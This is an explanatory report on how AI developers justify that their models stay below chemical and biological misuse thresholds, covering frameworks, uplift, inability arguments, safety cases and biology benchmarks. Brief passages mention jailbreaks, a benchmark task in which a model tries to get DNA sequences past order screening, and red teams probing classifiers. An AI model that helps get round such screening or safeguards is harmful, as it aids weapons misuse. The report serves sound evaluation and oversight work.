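# How AI developers justify, in their model reports, that a model stays below chemical and biological misuse thresholds

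## What are model reports and misuse thresholds?

A model report is the document that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer publishes with a new model to describe what the model can do, how the developer tested it, and what risks the tests found. Developers also call it a "system card" or "model card". One risk is that someone might use the model to make a chemical or biological (ChemBio) weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, have each set misuse thresholds in advance. These are levels of ChemBio capability at which they add protections. In the model report, the developer states whether the new model has reached such a threshold and gives its reasons. The developer makes that judgement itself, so outsiders assessing it have to start from the published reasons.

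OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July for a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, is a representative example. Much of it is unrelated to weapons, including tests of how often the models produce disallowed sexual or hateful content, how well they resist jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get round a model's refusals), how they answer health questions, and whether they accidentally overwrite a user's files. Near the top, OpenAI says in one sentence that it is treating all three models as "High" in biological and chemical risk. OpenAI added results from an automated attack tool on 3 August, so it is useful to note the date of the copy when citing a model report.

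### Model reports, safety frameworks and risk reports

The developer defines "High" in its safety framework, a standing policy that sets the capability thresholds and specifies what the developer will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

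A verdict in a model report applies only to the version of the framework in force at the time, and developers revise their frameworks at different rates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its model Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattack capability.

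Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess its models together and appear every three to six months, whether or not it launches a model. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and explains how risk reports differ from model reports. A model report mostly covers the capabilities of one model. A risk report also describes the protections around the models, includes models that Anthropic runs only internally, and ends with an overall estimate of risk. Anthropic gives that estimate in two forms: the risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose, and the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

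A lapse described in the August 2026 risk report shows why the extra document matters. Anthropic runs classifiers (separate programs that watch conversations and block dangerous ones) to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on 133 million conversations between Anthropic's contractors and the models from May 2025 to April 2026. Because the lapse was in how a safeguard was run over many months, a reader would be unlikely to look for it in a document about what one model can do.

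Model reports and risk reports overlap a good deal. Anthropic draws heavily on its model reports for the capability sections of its risk reports. Its policy also requires it to publish a risk analysis, without waiting for the next periodic report, when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The ChemBio argument for a new flagship model therefore has to appear around the time of launch.

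OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation and in May 2026 added a Frontier Governance Framework, which sets out how its practices line up with new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to use by employees, and another before outside release. OpenAI therefore makes some of its decisions well before anyone drafts the public report.

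The first readers of all this sit inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report, then pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, and at least 200 employees get the text without redactions. At OpenAI a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Outside, the readership is small and rather specialised:

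- METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report with access to non-public material. The section concerned automated AI research, not weapons.
- A group of outside reviewers went through Anthropic's ChemBio verdict on a single model, working from the public evidence, in MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.
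- The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worked through the August document, which runs to 186 pages. He noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of it and had not used that power.

Most other people learn about these documents from press coverage, which can leave out the chemical and biological part. According to The Next Web, most coverage of the August risk report led with Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models, and the lapse in the weapons classifiers got less attention.

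### Threat models, uplift, thresholds and safeguards

A threat model describes who might misuse a model, for what purpose, and which of the model's capabilities would help them. Anthropic's February risk report used two for ChemBio weapons. In the first, individuals or small groups with limited resources use AI to obtain an existing kind of weapon. In the second, better-funded actors, possibly with experts on the team, develop a new kind. The threat model determines which evidence is relevant. For example, a test of whether the model can coach a beginner through standard laboratory work is relevant to the first threat model but hardly relevant to an expert team, whose members already know how to do that work.

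Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already had, such as internet search. A model that only repeats what textbooks contain therefore gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. Uplift also depends on the baseline. If a developer compared each new model with the one before it, it could find a small uplift every time while the total grew large. Anthropic guards against this in its threshold for novel weapons by suggesting a fixed baseline, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

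A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the framework requires more protection. A developer can still release a model that crosses one. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High but released it, arguing that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits misuse, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers over its conversations, vetting the users who get fuller access, or protecting the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's classifiers.

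A developer can thus defend a release by arguing either that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or that it is capable enough but that safeguards keep malicious users from exploiting that capability. A claim that a model stays below a threshold is an argument of the first kind, so safeguards can't support it.

### How the developers word their thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds for chemical and biological misuse. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic training make known weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can help with novel weapons or replace rare expertise. Anthropic's model reports label these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, while its policy uses the headings "non-novel" and "novel" weapons production. OpenAI calls them High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has a single "critical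 capability level" for uplift with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | Kind of weapon | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic CB-1 (lower) | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "ASL-3" protections: classifiers, vetting of users exempt from them, continual searching for jailbreaks, security controls |
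| Anthropic CB-2 (higher) | A well-resourced team, for which the model replaces one of a small number (hundreds, say) of world-leading specialists | Novel weapons that could do harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on early detection and response |
| OpenAI High (lower) | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
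| OpenAI Critical (higher) | Experts; or nobody, if the model can run the whole production process through laboratory tools | Highly dangerous novel threats; for the automated route, already regulated biological agents as well | Safeguards during development too, whatever the plans for release |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift (single level) | Actors with low to medium resources | CBRN weapons capable of severe harm, with no line between known and novel | A reviewed safety case before general release; stronger security for the weights |

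The two lower thresholds are very similar. Both concern someone with modest training and a known type of weapon. Anthropic's also covers deploying the weapon and sets a bar of catastrophic damage, whereas OpenAI's is about creating the threat. A model that helped a novice make something dangerous but limited in reach might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

At the higher level the gap is wider. Anthropic's test is whether the model can stand in for a scarce human specialist across the whole course of the work, from design to dissemination. The imagined team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and lacks only that person. OpenAI's test is whether the model enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or can do the making by itself. Suppose a model could operate an automated laboratory and produce a known agent with no human help. On the wording it would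 reach OpenAI's Critical and fall outside Anthropic's CB-2, because nothing about the agent is novel. So "below the higher threshold" in an Anthropic report and in an OpenAI report are different claims, and a reader can't simply carry one over to the other. (Anthropic's current wording is also recent: Anthropic (2026) dates the revision to 26 May 2026.)

Google DeepMind's single level is even harder to match to the other companies' thresholds. "Low to medium resourced" covers the lone novice and actors with more resources, though fewer than the funded team in Anthropic's higher threshold. A finding that a Google model has not reached the level is mainly evidence about the lower threshold as the other two companies define it, and does not separately cover novel weapons.

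These thresholds use phrases that someone has to interpret, such as "significantly help" and "functionally substitute", rather than test scores. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine that a model has crossed a threshold. The company that writes a threshold also decides what would show that a model has crossed it. In a model report, the developer has to explain how test results show whether a model meets a threshold worded this way, and most of the disagreement about these reports concerns that step.

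### What depends on the determination

In February 2026, Anthropic was selling two models with different protections because it judged their capabilities differently. Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model, ran under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), part of Anthropic's graded set of controls. The ASL-3 protections included real-time classifiers, payments to outsiders who found ways around them, manual vetting of users who wanted an exemption, and controls against theft of the weights. Claude Sonnet 4, which was noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry, ran under ASL-2, for which Anthropic listed harmlessness training and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. A request screened by a real-time classifier on Opus 4.6 could therefore face only the model's own training on Sonnet 4.

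The determination also affects access. Because OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 as High, it reserves the most sensitive biological capabilities for trusted users, even though the models are open to the public. If the rating is too low, a dangerous capability lacks adequate protection, and if it is too high, legitimate researchers face unnecessary obstacles. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity safeguards create such friction for benign users, and biologists will probably face it too.

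The case for the higher threshold depends much more on the capability judgement alone. In the February risk report, Anthropic listed continued monitoring of capabilities as the only current mitigation against novel weapons, and classifiers for that threat as a possibility for later. It rated the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from non-novel weapons "very low but not negligible". Novel weapons therefore had the higher risk rating but less dedicated protection, on the ground that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced actors make them. The ASL-3 classifiers on Opus 4.6 might have caught some relevant requests anyway, but the plan included little else to address an error in the capability judgement.

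Developers differ in how firmly they commit to act when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI says its two levels map to specific operational commitments, and it will not deploy a model that reaches High until the safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel weapons, the industry-wide recommendation would probably mean securing model weights to around level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, which is enough to hold off well-resourced attackers. Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

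Mowshowitz doubts that either Anthropic or OpenAI would apply its thresholds literally. He expects a developer to rewrite a threshold if its model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on a plainly dangerous model even if the threshold as written doesn't cover it. He thinks both companies have made good release decisions so far. But he objects that thresholds were supposed to be agreed before a pending launch gave anyone a motive to reinterpret them, and he thinks the bar for changing them should be much higher than it is.

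### From the lower threshold to the higher one

The first frameworks set thresholds for models that did not yet exist, so developers could at first easily argue that their models stayed below them. OpenAI has since written that its December 2023 framework came well before models approached these capabilities. In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that all the company's models operated under ASL-2, and until spring 2025 developers usually concluded in their model reports that the model lacked the dangerous chemical or biological capability. In May 2025 Anthropic deployed its first models with dedicated bioweapon safeguards, as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the lower threshold had been passed. By July 2026 OpenAI was applying its High safeguards even to Luna, the cheapest of the GPT-5.6 models. Developers now argue that their models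 stay below a higher threshold. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used automated tests and studies with human participants to assess whether the model could replace the specialists needed to make a novel weapon, and concluded that it could not.

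## What must an argument that a model is below a threshold show?

A developer cannot directly test whether a model can replace a weapons specialist, because the test would be an attempt to make the weapon. Developers instead give the model safer tasks and infer from its failures what it could not do for a real attacker. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide to this kind of reasoning, calls it an inability argument. In its strict form, the claim is that the model is too weak to cause unacceptable harm even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction. A claim about a threshold is narrower, because it concerns particular people and a particular amount of help, but the reasoning is the same.

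### From a test score to a claim about risk

Suppose a developer reports that a model did badly on a set of questions about fixing failed laboratory experiments, and concludes that the model is below the threshold for helping people with basic training. For that to follow, all of these have to be true:

1. The developer ran the test properly.
2. The score reflects what the model can really do.
3. The misuse in question requires the ability that the test measures.
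4. A model without that ability cannot raise people's chances of success past the threshold.
5. All of this stays true for as long as people use the model.

Mistakes in running a test can raise or lower the score. For a claim of inability, the dangerous mistakes are those that lower it, because they make a capable model look safe. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting such tests, mentions grading so rigid that it rejects a correct answer for using different units. By contrast, METR (2025), reviewing OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, reported that an early version of ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, had overestimated performance. OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version.

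A test can run correctly and still understate a model's ability, for example because the prompts were poor or the model lacked tools that an attacker would give it. The model may also refuse to answer, which counts as a failure but doesn't show whether it could have answered. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) blurs the difference between refusal and inability when it offers refusal training as support for the claim that a system "is not capable of causing serious harm". Refusal training is a safeguard that an attacker may be able to bypass.

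Scores can overstate ability too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that test questions may resemble a model's training data, and that a model can solve some tests on genetic sequences from surface features such as sequence length. These flaws make a pass hard to interpret, but they don't weaken a claim that a model lacks an ability, since a model that fails despite the extra help is probably weak.

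Whether the misuse requires the tested ability is harder to check, because that depends on how people make weapons, not on the model. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of OpenAI's report on its 2024 model o1-preview, discusses a test of planning DNA-cloning experiments on which the model scored 39.4%, against 60% for human experts. A model could score below human experts on this test and still be quite useful to a novice, because the organisation that wrote the questions meant them for professional research and some threats don't require the skill.

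*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into six successive stages and finds that existing tests concentrate on the stages where the obstacle is information. Two later stages, where the obstacles are mostly physical or a lack of hands-on know-how, have no agreed tests. An inability argument only has to show that the model can't help with one stage that the attacker can't complete alone. But the stages most likely to qualify are among those that nobody yet tests well.

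Even then, the developer has to show that the missing ability limits the total amount of help. In their model of cyberattacks, which they adapt for biology, Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at successive stages, each one conditional on success so far:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In a hypothetical attack with four necessary stages, an unaided novice with a 30% chance of completing each stage has an overall chance of 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. A model that doubles the chance at three stages but gives no help with the fourth raises the total to 0.6³ × 0.3, or about 6.5%, an eightfold increase even though the model lacks a necessary ability. If the novice's chance at the fourth stage were one in a thousand, the same help would leave the total at about 0.02%. The missing ability therefore limits uplift only if the attacker has almost no other way of getting it.

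People disagree about whether hands-on laboratory skill is such an ability. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a post on how developers should test for weapons risk, treats this skill as a real barrier that takes months of learning from experienced scientists to overcome. A commenter there called it "a very thin line of defense", since many people already have the skill and could teach it. This is why *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists among its useful measures what the actor already has, which bottleneck the model removes and which physical constraints remain.

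The argument must also show that the model will stay below the threshold after release. Developers test a model beforehand, but users then spend months finding better prompts and connecting it to new tools. According to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Anthropic found that Claude 3 triggered none of its hard tests for weapons capability, but estimated a 30% chance of the model triggering at least one within three months. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say how performance might change over the next three to six months. For developers who publish the weights, the period is 12 to 24 months, because they can't recall a model that anyone may have copied.

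### Rule-out and rule-in scores

A developer treats the capability of concern as absent if the model scores below the rule-out score on a test, and as present if it scores above the rule-in score. The same test can rarely provide both scores.

*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* argues that a low score is strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the test is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. Any model that could do the real task could also pass the easier test. Passing the test doesn't show that a model can do the real task, because many models that would be useless for that task can also pass.

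In an invented example, a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has the dangerous capability. It believes that a model with the capability would pass the easy test 98% of the time, and a model without it 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a fail lowers the developer's estimate to about 1%, while a pass raises it only to 29%.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that experts graded the model's answers to 120 biology questions and, where it answered directly, gave it 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy. The evaluators concluded that the model had an ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold. This is the less informative kind of result, because the developer can't use the test to show inability and hasn't shown that the model is dangerous either.

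A test score can rule in a dangerous capability only if the test is about as hard as the misuse itself. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a hypothetical large randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. If the AI group did much better, the result would be hard to explain away. But the post leaves open whether drastic action would be justified if 5% of participants succeeded, or only if 50% did. One reader also pointed out that if both groups did well, the finding would be alarming but the model would not be the cause.

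As models improve, developers replace the tests their models pass with harder ones. This works only until a test is as hard as the real task. A model could fail such a test and still be able to help with the task, so a low score would no longer show that the model is below the threshold. At the higher threshold, developers can use harder tests before they reach this limit, because helping an expert team develop a novel weapon is presumably very hard. But they also find it harder to identify the skills that such a team couldn't do without.

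### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer writes a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting and sets the rule-out score at 60%, the score science undergraduates get. The model answers 18 of 33 questions correctly, or 54.5%.

That is below 60%, but 33 questions are a small sample of the ones the developer could have asked, and a different 33 might have suited the model better. A 95% confidence interval allows for this. For a score p on n questions, the simplest formula is

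p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which here gives 0.545 ± 0.170, or a range from about 38% to just over 71%. Since the range takes in scores well above 60%, the developer has not ruled the capability out. On a test of this length the model would have had to get 14 or fewer right before the top of the range fell below the line.

Suppose instead that the test has 330 questions and the model gets 180 right. The score is still 54.5%, but the interval narrows to between about 49% and 59.9%, so the developer can only just rule the capability out. The stricter exact binomial formula puts the top of the interval almost exactly at 60%, so the choice of formula could decide the result. Running the original 33 questions ten times would not have had the same effect, because repeat runs average out the randomness in the model's answers but don't add new questions.

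This arithmetic concerns only whether the model would score below 60% on questions of this kind. If every question is about a technique the attacker could skip, the model could score zero on 3,300 of them and still help the attacker just as much. The developer would have precisely measured an ability that the misuse doesn't require, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

### Fixing the thresholds before the test

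The developer in the example chose 60% before it saw the result. A developer that first sees a score of 62%, with a launch date approaching, can probably find plausible reasons to set the cutoff at 65%. Pre-registration guards against this. Before running the test, the developer records, in public or with a credible third party, which results will lead to which conclusion. Other sciences have widely adopted the practice since discovering that many of their published findings did not replicate.

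Pre-registration also forces a developer to make its conclusion falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would change it. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer tells the British and American government testing institutes in advance that it will move the model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points. If a developer instead reads low scores as proof of safety and high scores as proof that the test was too easy, the tests don't inform its conclusion, because no score could count against the model.

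In the case of gpt-oss-120b, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model High. An earlier model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the rating seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. OpenAI first answered that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. Undisclosed thresholds may constrain the staff who know them, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has changed them.

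Anthropic's policy, by contrast, no longer names in advance the evaluations that would indicate a crossed threshold. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy did, as Anterola and colleagues point out, but version 3.2 calls for "a compelling argument" and leaves the judgement to be made in the model report.

A developer can register its criteria in advance and still exercise judgement. Judgement is useful because new tests keep arriving, the opinion of an expert who has spent a week working with a model doesn't reduce easily to a score, and a number fixed in advance can be badly chosen. In an early OpenAI study, for example, a rating of 8 out of 10 from an expert counted as a sign of increased concern, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen the figure fairly arbitrarily. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to change its interpretation afterwards if it says so openly. METR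 suggests that developers could update their thresholds regularly, provided they share each update with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests it applies to.

### How developers word the conclusion

Developers end these arguments with similarly worded claims that require different amounts of evidence. The strongest is "the model lacks the capability", which is justified only if every step in the reasoning from test score to risk holds. Anthropic makes this kind of claim when it states that Claude Opus 4.7 did not pass the CB-2 threshold.

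The value of the statement "We found no evidence that it has the capability" depends on how hard the developer looked. A developer that ran one short test could write it truthfully. In 2025, OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High threshold. OpenAI could have had substantial evidence and still truthfully said that none of it was definitive, and it treated the model as High anyway.

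A developer that says "we cannot rule it out" concedes that its inability argument has failed somewhere, but does not claim that the model is dangerous. This is the usual reason for precautionary treatment, in which the developer applies a threshold's safeguards before determining whether the model has reached it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* took roughly this position on the tests available at the time. Epoch AI did not think the tests gave strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, largely because of limits on what the tests could show, but it still judged Anthropic largely justified in activating its ASL-3 protections.

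The same result can support two of these wordings. In the worked example, where the model got 18 of 33 questions right, the developer could truthfully say either that it had found no good evidence of a score above 60% or that it could not rule one out. The developer will probably release the model with ordinary protections if it acts on the "no evidence" wording, but will add the stronger ones if it acts on "cannot rule it out". A reader who sees "no evidence" should therefore look for the size of the test and the interval around the score.

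Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) words its conclusion differently, saying that the open release of a coding model is "unlikely to lead to additional risk" of the catastrophic outcomes described in Meta's framework. Read literally, this is a claim about how much risk the release adds. It could be true of a quite capable model if equally capable ones were already available, so it isn't a claim that the model is unable to help cause those outcomes.

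### Safety cases

Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the railways have long had to write out arguments of this kind in full, as safety cases. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A model report usually contains the pieces of such an argument, but in a safety case the developer must also explain how the pieces connect and what could be wrong with each connection.

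*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for misuse in cyberattacks, in which the top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template breaks this claim into specific scenarios, starting with the least demanding, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with anything worse. In one scenario, the model lets a person with no security training find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice. For each scenario, the developer picks proxy tasks, here security puzzles with a hidden string to capture, and measures how well people at each skill level do on them. The developer then argues from the model's scores that the model cannot raise the untrained person to the apprentice's level.

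At each step, Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", reasons why the evidence might not support the claim. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on. Pre-registration does not prevent this, since a developer can pre-register a badly chosen task. An attacker may also have better data for fine-tuning the model than the evaluators had. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds a case of circular reasoning, in which the people who built the test had already assumed that AI systems lack the ability.

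The template has a gap that is a particular problem for the higher ChemBio threshold, CB-2. Developers can list known types of cyberattack and test for them, but Goemans and colleagues accept that nobody may be able to foresee novel ones. For those, they rely on watching for new attacks after release and taking the model offline if necessary. They concede that harm may come too fast for this to work and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a product down. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and waiting to see whether someone develops one is a poor substitute for a test because a single success could be catastrophic.

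They also note that their template treats each claim as simply true or false, and suggest that attaching probabilities would be more accurate. If each of the five conditions listed earlier had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole argument would have a 59% chance of being sound. A developer that is fairly confident in every step may therefore have much less reason to be confident in the conclusion than it thinks. The remaining 41% is not the chance that the model is dangerous, since a model can be harmless even when the argument for its safety is unsound.

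A developer needs a different safety case once its tests show that a model has the capability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that would give novices real help and argues that its safeguards keep the risk low. The paper's hypothetical developer pays a red team to look for ways past the safeguards, uses the time this takes to estimate the risk, and keeps the search going after release so that it can fix a failing safeguard, or restrict access, before the risk passes the limit. A developer that relies on the model's inability has no such safeguard to fix, and if users find a better way to draw out the model's abilities six months after launch, the developer will have to test the model again to learn that its argument no longer holds.

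## How far can benchmark scores rule a capability out?

Much of the evidence in an inability argument comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually graded by software. In June 2025 Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests in the leading developers' latest model reports. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks are easy to rerun, and outsiders can compare the scores between companies and over time. But an inability argument needs low scores, and by late 2026 even models that anyone can download were outscoring human experts on the best-known biology tests.

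### The tests that recur

Epoch AI considers the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) much more informative about real misuse than the other common question sets. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. The questions cover fixing problems in virology experiments, and the writers aimed to test practical knowledge that a web search wouldn't turn up. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas.

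The experts' score is low partly because of the format. In the version SecureBio recommends, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model has to select all the correct ones and no others. Someone guessing at random among four statements has a 1-in-15 chance of choosing the right set, compared with 1 in 4 when only one answer is right. With ten statements, the chance is below 1 in 1,000.

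Two other SecureBio tests use this format. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory knowledge. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test requires free-form answers to research problems that only a handful of specialists could solve. It is the most relevant of the four to the higher threshold, which Anthropic defines partly by whether a model can replace a scarce specialist.

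LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests everyday research skills. The original has 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories, according to the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), which mistakenly calls it LABBench2, the name of its successor. Developers mostly use four of the categories: ProtocolQA (finding the error in a laboratory protocol), SeqQA (working with DNA and protein sequences), Cloning Scenarios (planning DNA-cloning experiments) and FigQA (reading scientific figures). Epoch AI doubts that ProtocolQA measures much that matters for misuse. The errors in its questions were added artificially to published protocols, and an attacker could look up the correct version.

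The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that had 4,157 questions when it was released. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes the questions as precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information, so the test could be published without revealing the hazardous information itself. It was meant to help researchers remove dangerous knowledge from models. Epoch AI thinks many of the questions resemble a science quiz more than laboratory work.

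Several developers also test tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up in practice and seldom write down. For its model o1, OpenAI used a multiple-choice test and a set of 50 open-ended questions drawn from problems that virologists and molecular biologists had met in their careers. OpenAI's 2026 model report *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* includes TroubleshootingBench, in which the model must find and fix real errors in protocols written by experts. Meta uses BioLP-Bench, which makes the task harder by mixing the one fatal mistake in a protocol with harmless changes that the model should ignore.

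*LifeSciBench*, a set of 750 expert-level research problems, notes that isolated questions with clean answers, such as those in these question sets, show little about whether a model can handle the judgement calls in real scientific work. Longer tasks are meant to fill that gap. In SecureBio's ABC-Bench, the model works as an agent, meaning that it plans its own steps and runs software over a long session. The Fragment Design task is to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could order and reassemble. The Screening Evasion task is to get a sequence past the software that checks DNA orders for dangerous material. Each task has only ten target sequences.

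The table gives 2026 scores on the four SecureBio question sets. The scores for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), which compares the company's model Beam with 12 others. The GPT-5.6 Sol scores come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference score | Best of 13 open-weight models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
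| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCT | 107 text-only, select all correct | 21.1% | 56.4% | about 54% |
| HPCT | 100, select all correct | 31% | 61% | – |
| MBCT | 200, select all correct | 33% | 59.3% | 60% |
| World-Class Biology | 96, free-form answers | 14% | 47.9% | 68% |

The last two columns are only roughly comparable. Reflection AI used a version of VCT from late July 2026, which is newer than the one SecureBio used to test GPT-5.6 Sol. Reflection AI also graded World-Class Biology with a jury of three open-weight models.

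### Which tests still separate models

Anthropic's Claude 4 report called VCT saturated because the model had beaten the experts. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the highest score at the time was 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement. Anthropic still had a point, because a test is no longer useful for ruling out a capability once every model of interest scores above the cutoff for "safe", even if it still separates stronger models from weaker ones.

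World-Class Biology still separates models well. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about nine points higher than GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous flagship, and 20 points higher than the best open-weight model. On MBCT, GPT-5.6 Sol and the best open-weight model were less than a point apart, and on VCT the open-weight model was slightly ahead. Open developers may have caught up on practical laboratory knowledge but not on rare expertise. Flawed questions could also be lowering all models' scores, but Epoch AI considered it implausible that half of VCT was unanswerable, given how carefully its writers reviewed the questions.

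On HPCT, the top five open-weight models scored within one point of each other, and the gap between first and last was 12.7 points. On a 100-question test, two scores in that range have to differ by almost 14 points to be significantly different under the simplest formula for independent samples. Comparing the models question by question would be more sensitive, but HPCT clearly doesn't rank these models very precisely.

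WMDP is close to useless for ruling a capability out. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that scores on WMDP's biology questions levelled off well below 100%, which suggests errors in the test. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, all four models scored between 78% and 86% on those questions. One of the four was Meta's own, a fairly small model built for writing code.

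Parts of LAB-Bench are also saturated. Models have passed the human score on Cloning Scenarios, and *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) cites several near-perfect or better-than-human results as a reason for replacing the original. The new version has more than 1,900 tasks. It drops multiple choice and often requires the model to find the relevant paper, file or database entry. The same models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it than on the old tests. A developer that reports only the original LAB-Bench in 2026 is therefore using a test that its creators have replaced.

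*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a set of 65 tasks from October, found that current frontier models still struggle to produce complete, valid plans for DNA cloning. LABBench2 has a similar section, but it has only 14 tasks, so each one is worth about seven percentage points. Scores on the agentic tasks vary by task. Of the 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested, three got a perfect score on Fragment Design and 11 solved every target at least once, so that test is saturated, but the best average score on Screening Evasion was 46.2%.

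### Scoring below the experts

The simplest argument from a benchmark is that the model scored below human experts and so cannot replace them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, call expert performance a natural line for ruling out risk. But a developer has to decide which expert score to use. On OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the median expert scored 57% and the experts' consensus answers scored 80%. Every o1-series model in the comparison scored between the two, so OpenAI could truthfully have described each one as above or below expert level, depending on which score it used.

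The experts behind SecureBio's reference scores answered only questions in their own fields. A model that matches their average across a whole test therefore has a wider range of knowledge than any one of them, even though it is no better than the relevant specialist on a typical question. Such a model could help a small group of attackers, who would otherwise have to find several specialists.

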